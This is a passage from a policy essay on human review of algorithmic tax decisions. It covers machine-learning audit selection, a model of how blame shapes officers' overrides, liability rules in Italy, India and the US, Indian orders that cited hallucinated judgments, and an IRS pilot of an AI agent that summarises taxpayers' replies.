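Research in Italy is more favourable to algorithms. *Refining public policies with machine learning* (Battaglini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the tax authority would detect more evasion if it replaced its least promising audits with others chosen by machine learning. But Knebelmann and colleagues point out that the study analyses past audits and did not test the algorithm in use against the existing process.

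This makes the Italian estimate harder to interpret. Researchers know how much a firm evaded only if somebody audited it, so they have to infer what the replacement audits would have found. If inspectors had avoided certain firms because they knew from information outside the data that those firms were honest, the algorithm could look better than it is. The estimate also assumes that inspectors would carry out the new audits, which inspectors in Senegal often didn't do.

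The EU Tax Observatory reports a similar estimate for Pakistan. Audits chosen by machine learning would bring in 285,000 rupees each after costs, whereas the real programme lost 173,000 rupees per audit. This gap reflects badly on officials only to the extent that the programme relied on their judgement. The same research found it better to choose audits for their long-run deterrent effect than for the money they recover immediately, so the algorithm or inspector that recovers the most money this year may not be the best one for the tax authority.

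### Why the results differ

Data quality probably explains much of the difference between the two Senegalese experiments. In Dakar, the researchers built their formulas from assessors' 4,916 valuations of a representative sample of properties. The audit researchers had no comparable sample of firms whose true evasion they already knew. Their score was closer to a checklist of warning signs based on international practice.

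The tasks also differ. A property's value depends mostly on its location and size, which the owner can't easily hide from satellite images. The simpler formula explained about 86% of the variation in the assessors' (log) valuations. A firm that evades tax, by contrast, tries to make its return look normal. An inspector may have heard that the firm has opened a second warehouse, but a score based on tax and customs records can reflect the warehouse only if it appears in those records.

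Finally, the audit inspectors were highly skilled, while the Dakar officials were temporary staff. Many of the Dakar officials paid rents near the bottom of the market and may have had little experience of expensive property. Inspectors also probably learn more from their work, because an inspector normally learns what an audit found, while a valuer who guesses too low may never find out.

The two experiments differed in their data, task and officials, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Finding out would require another study, for example one that gave the Dakar formula to experienced valuers or trained the audit score on a large sample of random audits.

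An experiment outside tax suggests that officials' knowledge can matter even in work that seems routine. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did not. Somebody could add a rule to make the algorithm do the same, but they would first have to notice what the managers were doing. A simpler intervention in the same experiment, suggesting completion dates, raised the share completed on time by about 4 points.

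### Choosing a case and reviewing a determination

None of these experiments tested whether officials can review a machine's output. In Dakar, officials never saw the formula's figure, so they could not correct it. In the audit experiment, inspectors chose one half of the programme and the score determined the other.

Choosing cases and reviewing them are different skills. An inspector may choose audits well because she knows that many caterers take cash, but she can't work out from this whether £9,000 in one caterer's account was a loan. An officer who can't spot suspicious returns could still read the loan agreement and correct the bill.

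Choosing firms to audit and approving tax assessments also need different standards. An inspector who chooses 100 firms and finds serious evasion in 30 of them may have done very well, but an officer who approves 100 assessments when only 30 are right has done terribly. A tax authority therefore can't use its inspectors' success in choosing audits as evidence that its officers protect people from wrong bills.

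The Dakar results don't show that officers are bad reviewers either. An official who is less accurate than software on average can still improve on it if she overrides it only where she knows more. Suppose software values 100 properties with an average error of 30%, which would rise to 55% if an official replaced every figure with her own. Suppose also that she has seen signed leases for 10 of the properties, and that her average error on those would be 5%, compared with the software's 60%. If she replaces only those 10 figures, the average error across all 100 falls to 24.5%.

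Knebelmann and colleagues come closest to testing this when they rebuild the simpler formula with the officials' own valuations as an extra input. The share of properties valued within 30% of the assessors' figure rose from 58% to 63%, so the officials' valuations added some information, but not much. Where officials had met the owner, they also trailed the formula that used officials' inputs by a smaller margin, which was no longer statistically significant, although they still did much worse on expensive properties.

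That calculation weighs the officials' valuations by the same rule in every case. A reviewer could do better by concentrating on the cases where she has a lease to consult, or worse by trusting her hunches about expensive houses. She could also accept the formula's figure once she had seen it.

All of these algorithms estimate values or rank cases, and none interprets tax law. A language model that drafts the reasons for an assessment may apply the wrong rule. An officer who estimates rents in Dakar poorly might still spot that mistake immediately, but she might miss it if the draft reads well and cites a real section of the Act.

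## How fear of blame and liability favours the machine's answer

An officer who notices that the software's draft applies the wrong rule may still sign it. Sceptics of human review expect this because they think overriding the software is riskier for her than agreeing with it. Whether they are right depends on what happens to officials who get a case wrong, and the rules on this differ considerably between countries.

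### When it pays to depart

A simple model, with made-up numbers, illustrates the officer's choice. Let p be her estimate of the probability that the software's output is wrong, F the blame she expects if she follows a wrong output, and D the blame she expects if she overrides a correct one. Overriding also means extra work, c, whether or not the output is correct, because she has to write a justification or get a supervisor's approval.

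Signing then costs her pF on average, and overriding costs her (1 − p)D + c. If she considers only her own costs, she departs from the output only if

p > (D + c) / (F + D)

With F = 1, D = 4 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.90, so the officer signs a draft that she thinks is 85% likely to be wrong. Raising F to 4 lowers the threshold to about 0.56. An officer who cared only about accuracy, and considered both kinds of mistake equally bad, would depart from the draft whenever p was above 0.50.

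If c is at least as large as F, she never departs, even when she is certain that the software is wrong. This may happen when correcting a £40 mistake takes an hour and a supervisor's signature, and nobody will trace the mistake to her. In the model, she can also override too often. With F = 4, D = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.30, so she rejects drafts that she thinks are 65% likely to be right. This would look like algorithm aversion, although she is only protecting herself.

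F and D depend on both the penalty for a mistake and the chance that someone discovers it. Suppose the supervisor faces a penalty of 8 for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong signature, but her employer discovers a tenth of the wrong overrides and half of the wrong signatures. Then D, the expected penalty for a wrong override, is 0.8, and F, the expected penalty for a wrong signature, is 1. If overriding took no effort, she would override the machine when p, the probability that it is wrong, was above 0.44, despite the harsher penalty for a wrong override. If c, the effort of overriding, is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.72.

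In tax, it is hard to say whether wrong approvals or wrong overrides are easier to discover. The caterer in Leeds may object if an officer wrongly leaves £9,000 in her income, but she won't complain if the officer wrongly takes it out. On the other hand, software can log every override, which gives an auditor a list of cases to examine, while nobody has a similar list of wrong approvals.

### Whose money the mistake costs

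Blame also depends on who loses from the mistake. Software can propose too much tax or too little, so an officer who overrides it may risk either the treasury's money or the taxpayer's.

| The officer disagrees because she thinks | If she signs and the software was wrong | If she departs and the software was right |
|---|---|---|
| the software's figure is too high | the taxpayer pays too much | the treasury gets too little |
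| the software's figure is too low | the treasury gets too little | the taxpayer pays too much |

A rule that punishes officials for losing revenue gives them a reason to choose the higher tax figure, so it favours the machine's answer only when the machine has proposed more tax than the officer would.

Italy has a rule of this kind, under which the Court of Auditors can make officials compensate the state for losses they cause intentionally or through gross negligence. An officer who wrongly removed €9,000 from a taxpayer's income would cost the treasury the tax on it. If she wrongly left the money in, the treasury would have the tax, at least until the taxpayer won it back. Liability for lost revenue therefore raises D in this case but has little effect on F.

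Italian lawyers use the term "defensive administration" when officials choose what is safest for themselves over what is best for the public. Bottino (2024) points out that Italian officials face several uncoordinated kinds of liability at once.

In 2020 Italy tried to reduce the fear of acting by temporarily limiting liability for active conduct to intentional harm. According to the text quoted by the constitutional court (Corte costituzionale), this protection did not cover omissions or inaction. The court upheld the limit as a temporary measure, as announced in its *Comunicato del 16 luglio 2024* (2024). It added that the ordinary rules could not limit liability to intentional harm alone, and called for a general reform.

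The 2020 rule was meant for officials who put off decisions, and it does not fit a reviewing officer very well. Signing a draft and changing it are both actions, so the rule could protect her either way. It might not protect her if she fails to check the draft.

A 2023 tax decree lets officials cancel or reduce an assessment and limits their liability for findings of fact to intentional harm. Demetri (2025), in *La (non?) impugnabilità del rigetto dell'istanza di annullamento in autotutela*, welcomes this change but notes that parliament had authorised protection for findings of law as well. An officer who cancelled an assessment because she honestly believed a forged loan agreement would be protected, but she might not be if she had misread the statute. It is also less clear whether the protection covers an officer who removes an item from a draft before the authority has issued anything.

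Procedure can affect the other terms in the model. The tax agency's instructions in Agenzia delle Entrate's *Circolare n. 21/E* (2024) require offices to cancel assessments with certain obvious faults, such as an arithmetical error, the wrong taxpayer or a payment the office failed to count. A taxpayer who asks for this and gets no answer within 90 days can challenge the lack of a reply in court. That raises F, because ignoring the mistake can now cause the office trouble.

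When the fault is less obvious, the tax office can choose whether to cancel, and the taxpayer can't challenge its failure to respond. An officer who grants a cancellation request must give reasons in fact and law, while one who does nothing doesn't have to explain, so the burden falls mainly on the officer who acts. For complex or high-value requests, the office should also ask its regional directorate for an opinion first.

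This extra step makes cancelling an assessment more work, but it may also make it safer. Under a general reform of officials' liability, in force since 22 January 2026 according to LaPresse's *Court of Auditors bill meeting at Palazzo Chigi* (2026), following prevailing case law or the opinion of a competent authority is not gross negligence. If a regional directorate counts as such an authority, its opinion raises c and lowers D.

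The reform (*Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026) gives no such excuse to an official who relied on software. It defines gross negligence to include asserting a fact that the file indisputably rules out, or denying one that the file indisputably establishes. If a language model invents a deductible expense that the documents plainly contradict, and an officer signs off on it, the state loses revenue because she followed the machine, and the definition could well apply to her.

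The reform also caps the compensation an official owes at 30% of the loss or twice her gross annual pay, whichever is lower, unless she acted intentionally or unlawfully enriched herself. An officer who earns €40,000 would pay at most €2,700 for losing €9,000 of tax and €80,000 for losing €1 million. Officials who manage public resources must take out insurance against liability for gross negligence. For several kinds of tax settlement, officials are now liable only for intentional harm.

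Guido Carlino, president of the Court of Auditors, objects that the cap weakens deterrence and will encourage a more lenient approach to public money (LaPresse, *Court of Auditors Carlino verification functions and administrative accountability weakened*, 2025). Audit magistrates think the cap adds to a perception of impunity (Negri, *Reform of the Court of Auditors, from tomorrow more limits*). *Italy loosens court control over public tenders, amid protests* (Reuters, 2025) reports similar warnings about wasteful spending.

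These critics and the reformers disagree about whether fear is useful, but both assume officials respond to it. If Carlino is right that a lower D will make officials more lenient, the old rules presumably made some of them too strict. It is too early to tell whether tax officers have changed how they decide cases.

India creates a similar asymmetry by letting senior officials revise an officer's order, rather than by making the officer pay. Under section 263 of the Income-tax Act 1961, a commissioner can revise an assessing officer's order if it is wrong and harms the revenue. The 2025 Act that replaced it keeps a similar power. An officer who charges too much tax does not risk a revision under this section, and the taxpayer has to appeal or seek relief another way.

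The Indian rule also gives officers a reason to check before signing. Since 2015, the law has treated an order as wrong if the officer failed to make inquiries she should have made. If she accepted a low figure from software without looking into it, that order would be open to revision too. She would have a good defence for removing the £9,000 if she had obtained the loan agreement first. Revision by a senior official may also damage an officer's reputation, but the section itself imposes no penalty on her.

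### Fear among American tax officers

The United States has tried the opposite asymmetry. Section 1203 of the IRS reform act of 1998 lists ten kinds of misconduct for which the IRS must fire an employee unless its commissioner personally chooses a lesser penalty. Two concern employees' own taxes, and the other eight protect taxpayers and colleagues, for example from harassment or unapproved seizures of property.

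The law frightened staff. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) surveyed a random sample of auditors and tax collectors, of whom 350 (77%) replied. At least two-thirds were somewhat or very afraid that a taxpayer would make an allegation against them and that they would be investigated. Half were not at all confident that they would escape discipline for an honest mistake, and another 18% had little confidence.

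Few employees lost their jobs for violating someone's rights. From July 1998 to September 2002, investigators completed 2,130 cases under the eight provisions on taxpayers' and employees' rights. They found violations in 31, and the IRS fired nine people, or 0.4% of those investigated if each case concerned a different person. Allegations of harassment or retaliation made up 1,680 of these cases and led to one firing. Some complaints were tactical. For example, IRS officials told GAO of a tax representative who routinely made allegations when enforcement staff contacted his clients.

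The fear may still have been reasonable. IRS investigations took over 200 days on average, and those by the Treasury's inspector general for tax took over 300, so even an officer who expected to be cleared could dread spending most of a year under suspicion. Investigators also found other misconduct in 800 cases where they didn't find a violation of section 1203. GAO's count covers all ten provisions of the section and doesn't include the penalties in those cases.

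Enforcement fell after 1998, and IRS managers thought fear of section 1203 was partly responsible. In GAO's survey, 67% of collection staff said the law had made them less likely to recommend seizing taxpayers' assets. GAO warned that this did not prove the law had caused the decline, since the IRS was also reorganising and Congress was changing the tax rules. Employees who thought each of those changes had affected their work more than section 1203 outnumbered those who thought it had affected their work less. Some of the abandoned seizures may also have been unjustified.

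Section 1203 had a weaker effect on work that was more like reviewing a determination. About half or more of the staff said it made no difference to how likely they were to request, review or question a taxpayer's documents. But 80% said their work took longer, and one described spending the extra time making sure taxpayers' rights were clear and protected at every step. GAO estimates that at least 60% thought the law promoted accountability and respect for taxpayers' rights to some degree.

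GAO's 2004 follow-up, *IRS' Efforts to Evaluate the Section 1203 Process for Employee Misconduct*, reports that allegations peaked at about 1,700 in 2000 and then declined. IRS officials told GAO that few recent allegations involved contact with taxpayers.

No software recommended those seizures. If it had, fear would probably have led officers to reject more of its recommendations, because section 1203 exposed them to complaints from the people whose property they took. Fear of such complaints makes officers prefer the milder action, whether software or a person proposes the harsher one. An officer might still feel safer seizing property on the software's advice than on her own initiative, since she could say that she had not singled anyone out.

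### Courts, managers and promotion

American tax officers also had less to fear from courts than from their employer. When someone sues over a federal employee's negligence at work, the law generally makes the government the defendant. A taxpayer who sues over unlawful collection likewise sues the United States. These rules protect the officer from a ruinous damages award, but not from a complaint, an internal investigation or a bad appraisal.

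F and D therefore depend on how officers are managed as well as on the law on damages. A manager can raise D without any legal rule by asking for explanations only when officers override the software. She can raise F by reopening a sample of approvals and discussing the mistakes with the officers who signed them. If she promotes the officers who close the most files, she raises c, since every override takes time they could have spent on another file.

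Legislators can regulate these incentives too. The 1998 act forbids the IRS to evaluate employees by records of tax enforcement results, so a manager may not reward an auditor for the amount of extra tax she assesses. This should reduce the pressure to accept a high figure from software. But it doesn't prevent pressure to work quickly, which the Polish job-centre clerks felt along with fear of their supervisors.

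The law on AI-assisted tax decisions gives officers little guidance about who will be blamed for errors. Jerković (2025), in *The Future of Tax Administration*, lists liability for incorrect algorithmic assessments among the key legal and ethical questions. An officer who doesn't know whether she will be blamed may act as if she will be.

### What mock jurors think of doctors

Medicine offers some experimental evidence on how people assign blame when a professional departs from AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The scenarios varied in whether the AI had recommended standard or unusual care and whether the doctor had followed that advice.

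Participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted the AI's advice to give standard care than if he rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, brought no similar benefit. A doctor could therefore protect himself by accepting standard advice, but could not count on protection for rejecting unusual advice.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to the officer's in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed, about 50% if the AI had missed it too, and about 56% if the radiologist had not used AI.

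These results support D being larger than F, but the difference is much smaller than in the first example. If we treat the two percentages as the expected blame, with F = 50, D = 73 and no cost of justification, the threshold is 0.59. Half of the participants still blamed a radiologist who had agreed with the machine when it was wrong, so agreeing with it still carried a substantial risk of blame.

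The results apply only partly to tax. Jurors decide whether a doctor should compensate a patient, while an officer mostly has to satisfy supervisors and auditors, who know the work and may have chosen the software. A missed bleed can also kill someone, whereas an authority can usually refund a wrong tax bill. The radiologist in the second study missed something the machine had found, but an officer who removes £9,000 because of a loan agreement can point to a document, and a supervisor might blame her much less for being deceived by it. The intuition that someone "was warned" could still apply to tax officers, but researchers would have to test it on the people who supervise them.

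### When accountability makes people check

Expecting to answer for a decision can also make people more careful. Adensamer and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions examined more of the available information before deciding and made fewer errors when working with an automated aid.

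The model above leaves this out because it gives the officer only two options, signing and overriding. Suppose she can also check the file at a cost of k, and that checking always reveals whether the output is wrong. If it is, she overrides it with the evidence in hand, at a cost of c and with no risk of blame. Checking then costs her k + pc on average, which is less than the cost of signing if

p > k / (F − c)

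provided that F is larger than c. D does not appear in this condition, because an officer who has seen the evidence no longer risks a wrong override.

In an earlier example, 30 of 1,000 drafts were wrong, and a draft that looked odd was wrong about 20% of the time. If c = 0.5, k = 0.2 and F = 1, she checks only drafts that are more than 40% likely to be wrong, so she signs the odd-looking ones without checking them. If F is 4 instead, the threshold falls to about 6%, so she checks all 121 odd-looking drafts and finds 24 of the 30 errors.

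On these assumptions, an authority that wants more checking should hold officers accountable for wrong approvals and make well-founded overrides easy to justify. Reducing the penalty for wrong overrides would matter less, unless officers often remain unsure after checking. This corrects the sceptics' argument that overriding the machine is a gamble, even when the officer can read the loan agreement first.

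However, raising F helps only if the officer can find the error. Adensamer and colleagues argue that people should not be held responsible for more than they have the power to decide. If she can see only the software's summary, k is effectively infinite. Punishing her for signing would then frighten her without making the tax bill more accurate, and she might start rejecting good drafts to protect herself.

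Software can also weaken accountability by giving officials something else to blame. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl which suggests that people can shift blame for bad outcomes more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person. Adensamer and colleagues also describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which responsibility is spread so widely that nobody clearly answers for a decision. An officer in that position may expect no blame for following the software. F is then zero, and in the model she will never check or override.

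They suggest that decision-makers might examine a system's suggestions more thoroughly if they had direct contact with the people affected. For instance, a tax authority could put the officer's name and telephone number on the caterer's closure notice. An officer who expects to explain the £9,000 to the caterer has a reason to find out where it came from. But if she expects angry calls, she may also avoid difficult decisions, as the American collectors seem to have avoided seizures.

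No published experiment seems to have varied the blame tax officers face for following or overriding AI and measured what they do. The closest evidence on tax officers' fear is GAO's survey, but it recorded their own perceptions and did not involve AI. The mock-juror studies measure blame but not how doctors respond to it, and the accountability experiment measures behaviour outside tax. Researchers could give officers the same drafts and tell a randomly chosen half that an auditor will examine their overrides, and the other half that the auditor will examine both overrides and approvals. They could then compare which files each group opens.

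## What the reviewing officer can see and has time to check

Penalising an officer for approving wrong drafts makes her more careful only if she can find the errors. She needs evidence that would reveal them and enough time to look at it.

### The evidence each output calls for

A fixed rule determines the penalty for filing a return late. To check a penalty, an officer needs the rule, the date the return was due and the date HMRC received it. The arithmetic is the part least likely to be wrong. If a taxpayer filed on time but the system recorded the wrong date, the program would apply the rule correctly to that date, and an officer who saw only the recorded date and the penalty would not notice the error. She would need the original record of receipt to find it.

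To check a risk score, the officer needs the reasons for it and the data behind them. If the software shows that the Leeds caterer's expenses are 88% of her turnover, against 55% for similar businesses, the officer can ask which businesses those are. A caterer who hires extra staff for weddings may look odd only because the software has compared her with cafés. It also helps to know how often returns with that score turn out to be wrong. As Nezhad Nisi and colleagues put it, a prediction is not proof, so even a well-calculated score doesn't settle what the caterer owes.

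The stated reasons can mislead. If the model is opaque, they may come from a second program built to explain it, and Nathwani notes that such programs generally give only approximations. The officer might read that high expenses raised the caterer's score when the postcode raised it more.

An officer checking a summary needs the original documents and a list of everything the taxpayer sent. Suppose the caterer sends 60 pages and the summary cites 12 of them. The officer can find out whether the summary's statements are true by reading those 12, but she has to look through the other 48 to find out whether it left out the loan agreement.

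### Reconstructing a model's reasons

Nathwani argues that opaque machine-learning models change how officers explain decisions. Before computers, an officer made a decision and could tell the taxpayer why. Conventional programs didn't change this much, because they either helped an officer to decide or carried out a decision that HMRC had already made. With an opaque model, the officer starts from a finished answer and works backwards to what might have produced it. She can say why she thinks the model proposed a high penalty for the caterer, but she can't be sure she is right.

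Nathwani objects to this because taxpayers rely on explanations to hold HMRC to account, and HMRC can use them to test its own system. If the model raised the penalty because of the caterer's postcode, a true explanation would expose the fault, but an officer who guessed that the penalty reflected poor record-keeping would unintentionally hide it. HMRC might therefore have to start with simpler models whose reasoning people can follow.

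One reply is that the officer can read the evidence, reach her own decision and give the taxpayer her true reasons for it, without having to explain the model.

Nathwani's own proposals allow for this kind of review. While a new model is on trial, officers would decide a share of the cases from the same information as the model but without seeing its answer. Nathwani distinguishes this from signing off on a decision the model has already made, which invites rubber-stamping.

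The reply is most convincing when the evidence can establish a right answer, and weaker for a penalty that depends on how careless the caterer was. If the software proposes a 20% reduction, the officer may find that reasonable, but she might have found 30% reasonable too, and she could write sincere reasons for either. To know whether the reasons are her own, somebody would have to ask for her figure before showing her the software's.

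Checking the model's work from the same information it had is a fair test of the model, but it can miss errors caused by gaps in that information. If nobody put the loan agreement on the file, the officer and the model will both add the £9,000, and their agreement will be little evidence that the bill is right. To protect the caterer, the officer needs to be able to look for evidence that the model never had.

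Nathwani also objects that if officers thoroughly redo every decision, the authority pays for the same work twice and brings back the inconsistency between officers that AI could have reduced. This is a good objection to redoing every decision, but an authority can have officers redo only some of them. In Britain the problem is still mostly hypothetical. Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025) reports that HMRC thought AI tools for automated decisions were still a few years away.

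### What an official learns from a flag

Nathwani recounts that in the childcare-benefits affair, the Dutch tax authority's use of AI led it to audit about 11,000 parents on a discriminatory basis. Tax Adviser adds that they were audited because of their non-Dutch nationality.

An official who doesn't know why the software flagged an application can still read it and decide it correctly, but she doesn't know where to look first and can't object to a reason she hasn't seen. If her screen shows that the applicant's nationality raised the score, she can question the model itself.

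If officials don't know why the model selected a file, they may miss this kind of bias even when they check each file carefully. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 5% of each group make a mistake. If the model sends officials 100 of the Dutch applications and 400 of the foreign ones, they will find about 5 mistakes by Dutch parents and 20 by foreign parents. They may conclude that foreign parents make four times as many mistakes and that the model is working well. To see the bias, someone would have to notice that the error rate is 5% in both groups and ask why the model selected so many more foreign parents.

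An official who did notice an error would also need a way to raise it. Tax Adviser reports that members of HMRC's Professional Standards Committee, which advises on how the department uses its powers, want defined routes for staff to report errors and have them corrected.

Knowing the reasons for a determination is not always enough to check it. When the Dutch authority disallowed claims because it suspected a childminding agency of fraud, officials presumably knew the reason, but they still needed evidence about each family.

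A model that screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, seems to give caseworkers no reasons for its flags. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, inferred this from government statements. Nathwani reports that caseworkers have to review each flagged request thoroughly. This duplicates less work than redoing a drafted determination would, because the model has only chosen the case and the caseworker still has to decide it. The model saves work on the requests that nobody reviews in depth.

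### Indian tax orders that cited non-existent cases

A citation is one of the easiest parts of a legal draft to check, since an official can search for the case by name. Yet Indian officials have signed a series of tax and customs orders that rely on nonexistent court judgments.

In an early example, the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal relied on four judgments when it decided, on 30 December 2024, whether a transaction involving Buckeye Trust was taxable. SpicyIP's *Phantom Precedents* (2025) reports that two were entirely made up, a third combined an invented name with another case's citation, and the fourth was real but irrelevant.

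The tribunal withdrew the order eight days later. According to *Buckeye Trust v. Registrar, ITAT* (2025), the trust feared bias because the same judge intended to rehear the case, and the tribunal's president eventually moved it to another bench. Moneylife's *‘AI-driven’ Tribunal Order Sparks Bias Fears* describes widespread speculation, but not a finding, that software had prepared the order.

In March 2025 an officer at India's National Faceless Assessment Centre, where staff assess returns without meeting the taxpayer, set the income of the company KMG Wires at 279.1 million rupees, though the company had declared 30.9 million. Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the Bombay High Court's ruling on the case, which involved two different failures.

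The officer had added 226.6 million rupees for loans from the company's directors, and had justified including balances from before the year began by citing three decisions that do not exist. The officer had also disallowed purchases of 21.6 million rupees, mainly on the ground that the supplier had not replied to a request for information. The supplier had in fact sent about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and other records 19 days before the order.

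In October 2025 the court quashed the assessment and told the officer to start again, this time giving the company a personal hearing and at least seven days' notice of any judgments to be relied on. The court did not decide whether the extra income was taxable. The tax department still maintained that the purchases were suspect, because its inspectors had found no such business at the supplier's address.

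Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* calls the false citations AI-generated. The court warned officials not to rely blindly on AI, but it did not establish where the officer had found the cases.

The source of the citations is also uncertain in a 2026 Delhi case, in which an official deciding an appeal cited six non-existent judgments. The Indian Express' *Delhi High Court flags use of ‘hallucinated’, AI-generated rulings* (2026) reports that an inspector supplied the citations and that the official, who blamed a heavy workload, put them in the order without checking them. The court set the order aside and would have considered disciplinary action if the official had not retired.

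A probationary tax officer in Gujarat admitted using AI to draft a goods and services tax (GST) order that cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments. Thyagarajan, in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*, reports that the officer apologised and attended training. The state's tax department issued instructions that AI may only assist decision-makers, and in August 2026 the Gujarat High Court warned that breaking them would be contempt. The court also quashed the order and the subsequent appeal proceedings, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026).

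Inexperience alone doesn't explain these orders, because the same court had already seen a similar one from a much more senior official. In February it wrote that a GST commissioner appeared to have followed AI-generated citations "without reading the actual judgments", according to The Indian Express' *GST commissioner accused of relying on AI-generated non-existing and unrelated orders*.

The largest sum was at stake in a customs case, in which an official imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a man accused of passing off natural diamonds as laboratory-grown ones to pay less duty. The Gujarat High Court dismissed his appeal in January 2026. In September the Supreme Court checked the official's citations one by one. *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026) reports that some of the cited cases did not exist and some real ones did not support the official's claims.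 The court set aside the penalty and sent the case to a different official.

It relied on an earlier ruling that courts must set aside a decision if even "an iota" of hallucinated material enters it, whether or not this affected the outcome. That gives officials a strong reason to check citations, but it also means a taxpayer who owes the money can get a sound determination set aside because it cites one nonexistent case. Joshi (2026), in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*, reports that the Bombay High Court set aside another customs order over similar concerns and that the department agreed to consider the matter afresh.

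These cases show that officials can sign drafts without even a quick check. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the orders whose citations officials did check, or the false citations that taxpayers never challenged. The people challenging the orders pointed out most of the false citations. A taxpayer without a lawyer would be less likely to look up the cited cases.

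Searching for judgments by name also catches only some of the errors. If an order cites six judgments, an official might confirm in six minutes that they all exist, but reading them to see whether they support the argument could take two hours. Software could confirm that they exist before the draft reached the official, so that she could spend her time reading them.

### An agent that reads the taxpayer's reply

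The IRS pilot raises a similar problem with facts. On 13 November 2026 Jim Clifford, who directs the agency's return integrity work, described a tool for handling potential fraud cases (FedScoop, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*).

Machine-learning models already pick out unusual returns, which the IRS compares with other data for signs of fraud or identity theft. The new agent would take over some of the work that follows. It would organise the correspondence, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sends back, "build a case" and pass it to an employee who is ready to decide. Clifford said that people would always make the judgments. He gave no date for deployment, but the IRS intends to extend the tool to other areas if it succeeds.

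Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), a research note, lists what FedScoop's report leaves open:

- whether the employee will get the taxpayer's original pages or only the summary
- whether the IRS will keep the summary, the documents behind it and a record of which version of the tool produced it
- whether taxpayers will learn that software read their reply
- how anyone would detect that the summary had left something out
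- whether the pilot already involves real taxpayers' cases.

The note describes a hypothetical woman whose return the IRS is holding while it checks her identity. She sends her lease, a letter from her employer and a utility bill to prove that she has moved. The summary says, in effect, that she provided address documents. An employee with a long queue reads this and keeps the hold in place.

Nothing in that summary is false, but a reviewing officer who could see only the summary could not judge whether the documents were convincing, or know that the agent had not read the employer's letter. Access to the originals would let her judge the documents, if she had time to open them. Links from each statement to its source page would help, but they would not lead her to a page the agent had ignored.

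The IRS manual forbids staff to use AI output unless a person has directly reviewed its accuracy. A reviewer probably can't check a summary without the documents it summarizes, so if the IRS follows its manual, it should presumably provide them. An employee could still confirm that every sentence is accurate without noticing an omission.

Clifford also told FedScoop that the IRS is 99% accurate at stopping attempted refund fraud through identity theft. That figure is for existing defences, and it doesn't measure how accurate the agent's summaries are or how many honest taxpayers those defences delay.

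The agent could prevent some mistakes. In the KMG Wires case, the officer recorded that no reply had arrived from a supplier, although its 100-page reply was available. Software that logged every reply and listed its contents would make that mistake less likely. For this purpose, a complete list of documents may be more useful than a polished summary, because it shows the officer that there is something to read.

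### Seven minutes a file

Suppose an officer has to approve 60 files in a 420-minute day. She has seven minutes for each, or about four seconds a page if a file contains a reply as long as the one in the KMG Wires case. Suppose also that a full recheck takes 45 minutes and always finds any error in the file. If she rechecks nine files, she has 15 minutes left to sign the other 51.

If 4% of files are wrong, a day's work contains 2.4 errors on average. Nine files chosen at random will contain an average of 0.36 errors (9 × 0.04), so she finds 15% of the day's errors. On roughly 69% of days, her rechecks will find none. Over 220 working days, she signs about 449 wrong determinations and corrects about 79.

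Rechecking all 60 files would take 2,700 minutes, a full day's work for more than six officers. An agency that has been losing staff, as the IRS has, is unlikely to assign that many to the task.

She can do much better if she has some way of knowing which files to open. The shares of errors in the last two rows of this table are assumptions.

| How she chooses files | Time spent choosing | Full rechecks | Share of errors in those files | Errors found per day |
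|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 9 | 15% | 0.36 |
| Software lists nine files whose totals don't match the bank statements | none | 9 | 50% | 1.20 |
| She spends two minutes on each file, comparing the summary with a list of documents | 120 minutes | 6 | 60% | 1.44 |

In the last row she does fewer full rechecks but finds four times as many errors as she would by choosing files at random. But longer screening soon leaves too little time for rechecks. At five minutes a file, she could fully recheck only two files a day, so she could correct at most two errors even if her suspicions were always right.

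She can also check only the riskiest part of each file. Suppose she spends ten minutes on the largest disputed item in each of 42 randomly chosen files and finds half of the errors in those files. The 42 files contain 1.68 errors in total on average, so she finds 0.84, more than twice as many as she would with nine full rechecks. On these assumptions, a ten-minute check takes 22% as long as a full recheck, so it is the better use of her time if it reveals more than 22% of errors.

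A targeted check will miss errors that leave no sign. If the agent failed to detect the loan agreement attached to the caterer's letter, the agreement will appear in neither the summary nor the list of documents. A confidence rating from the software may not help, since it could be high for a summary of only the pages the software read. The officer should therefore use a few of her rechecks on files chosen at random, although each will usually find less than a targeted recheck.

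The choice of signal also affects who benefits from the rechecks. If the software lists only files where a third party reported income that the draft leaves out, all nine rechecks will mainly find bills that are too low, which protects the authority's revenue. To find bills that are too high, the officer could look for files where the taxpayer disputed a figure or sent pages that the summary doesn't cite.

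## What the law counts as a human decision

An officer who has an average of seven minutes per file can fully recheck a few cases only by approving the others after a glance. Countries' laws differ on whether that glance makes the determination a human decision, and on what happens if it doesn't.

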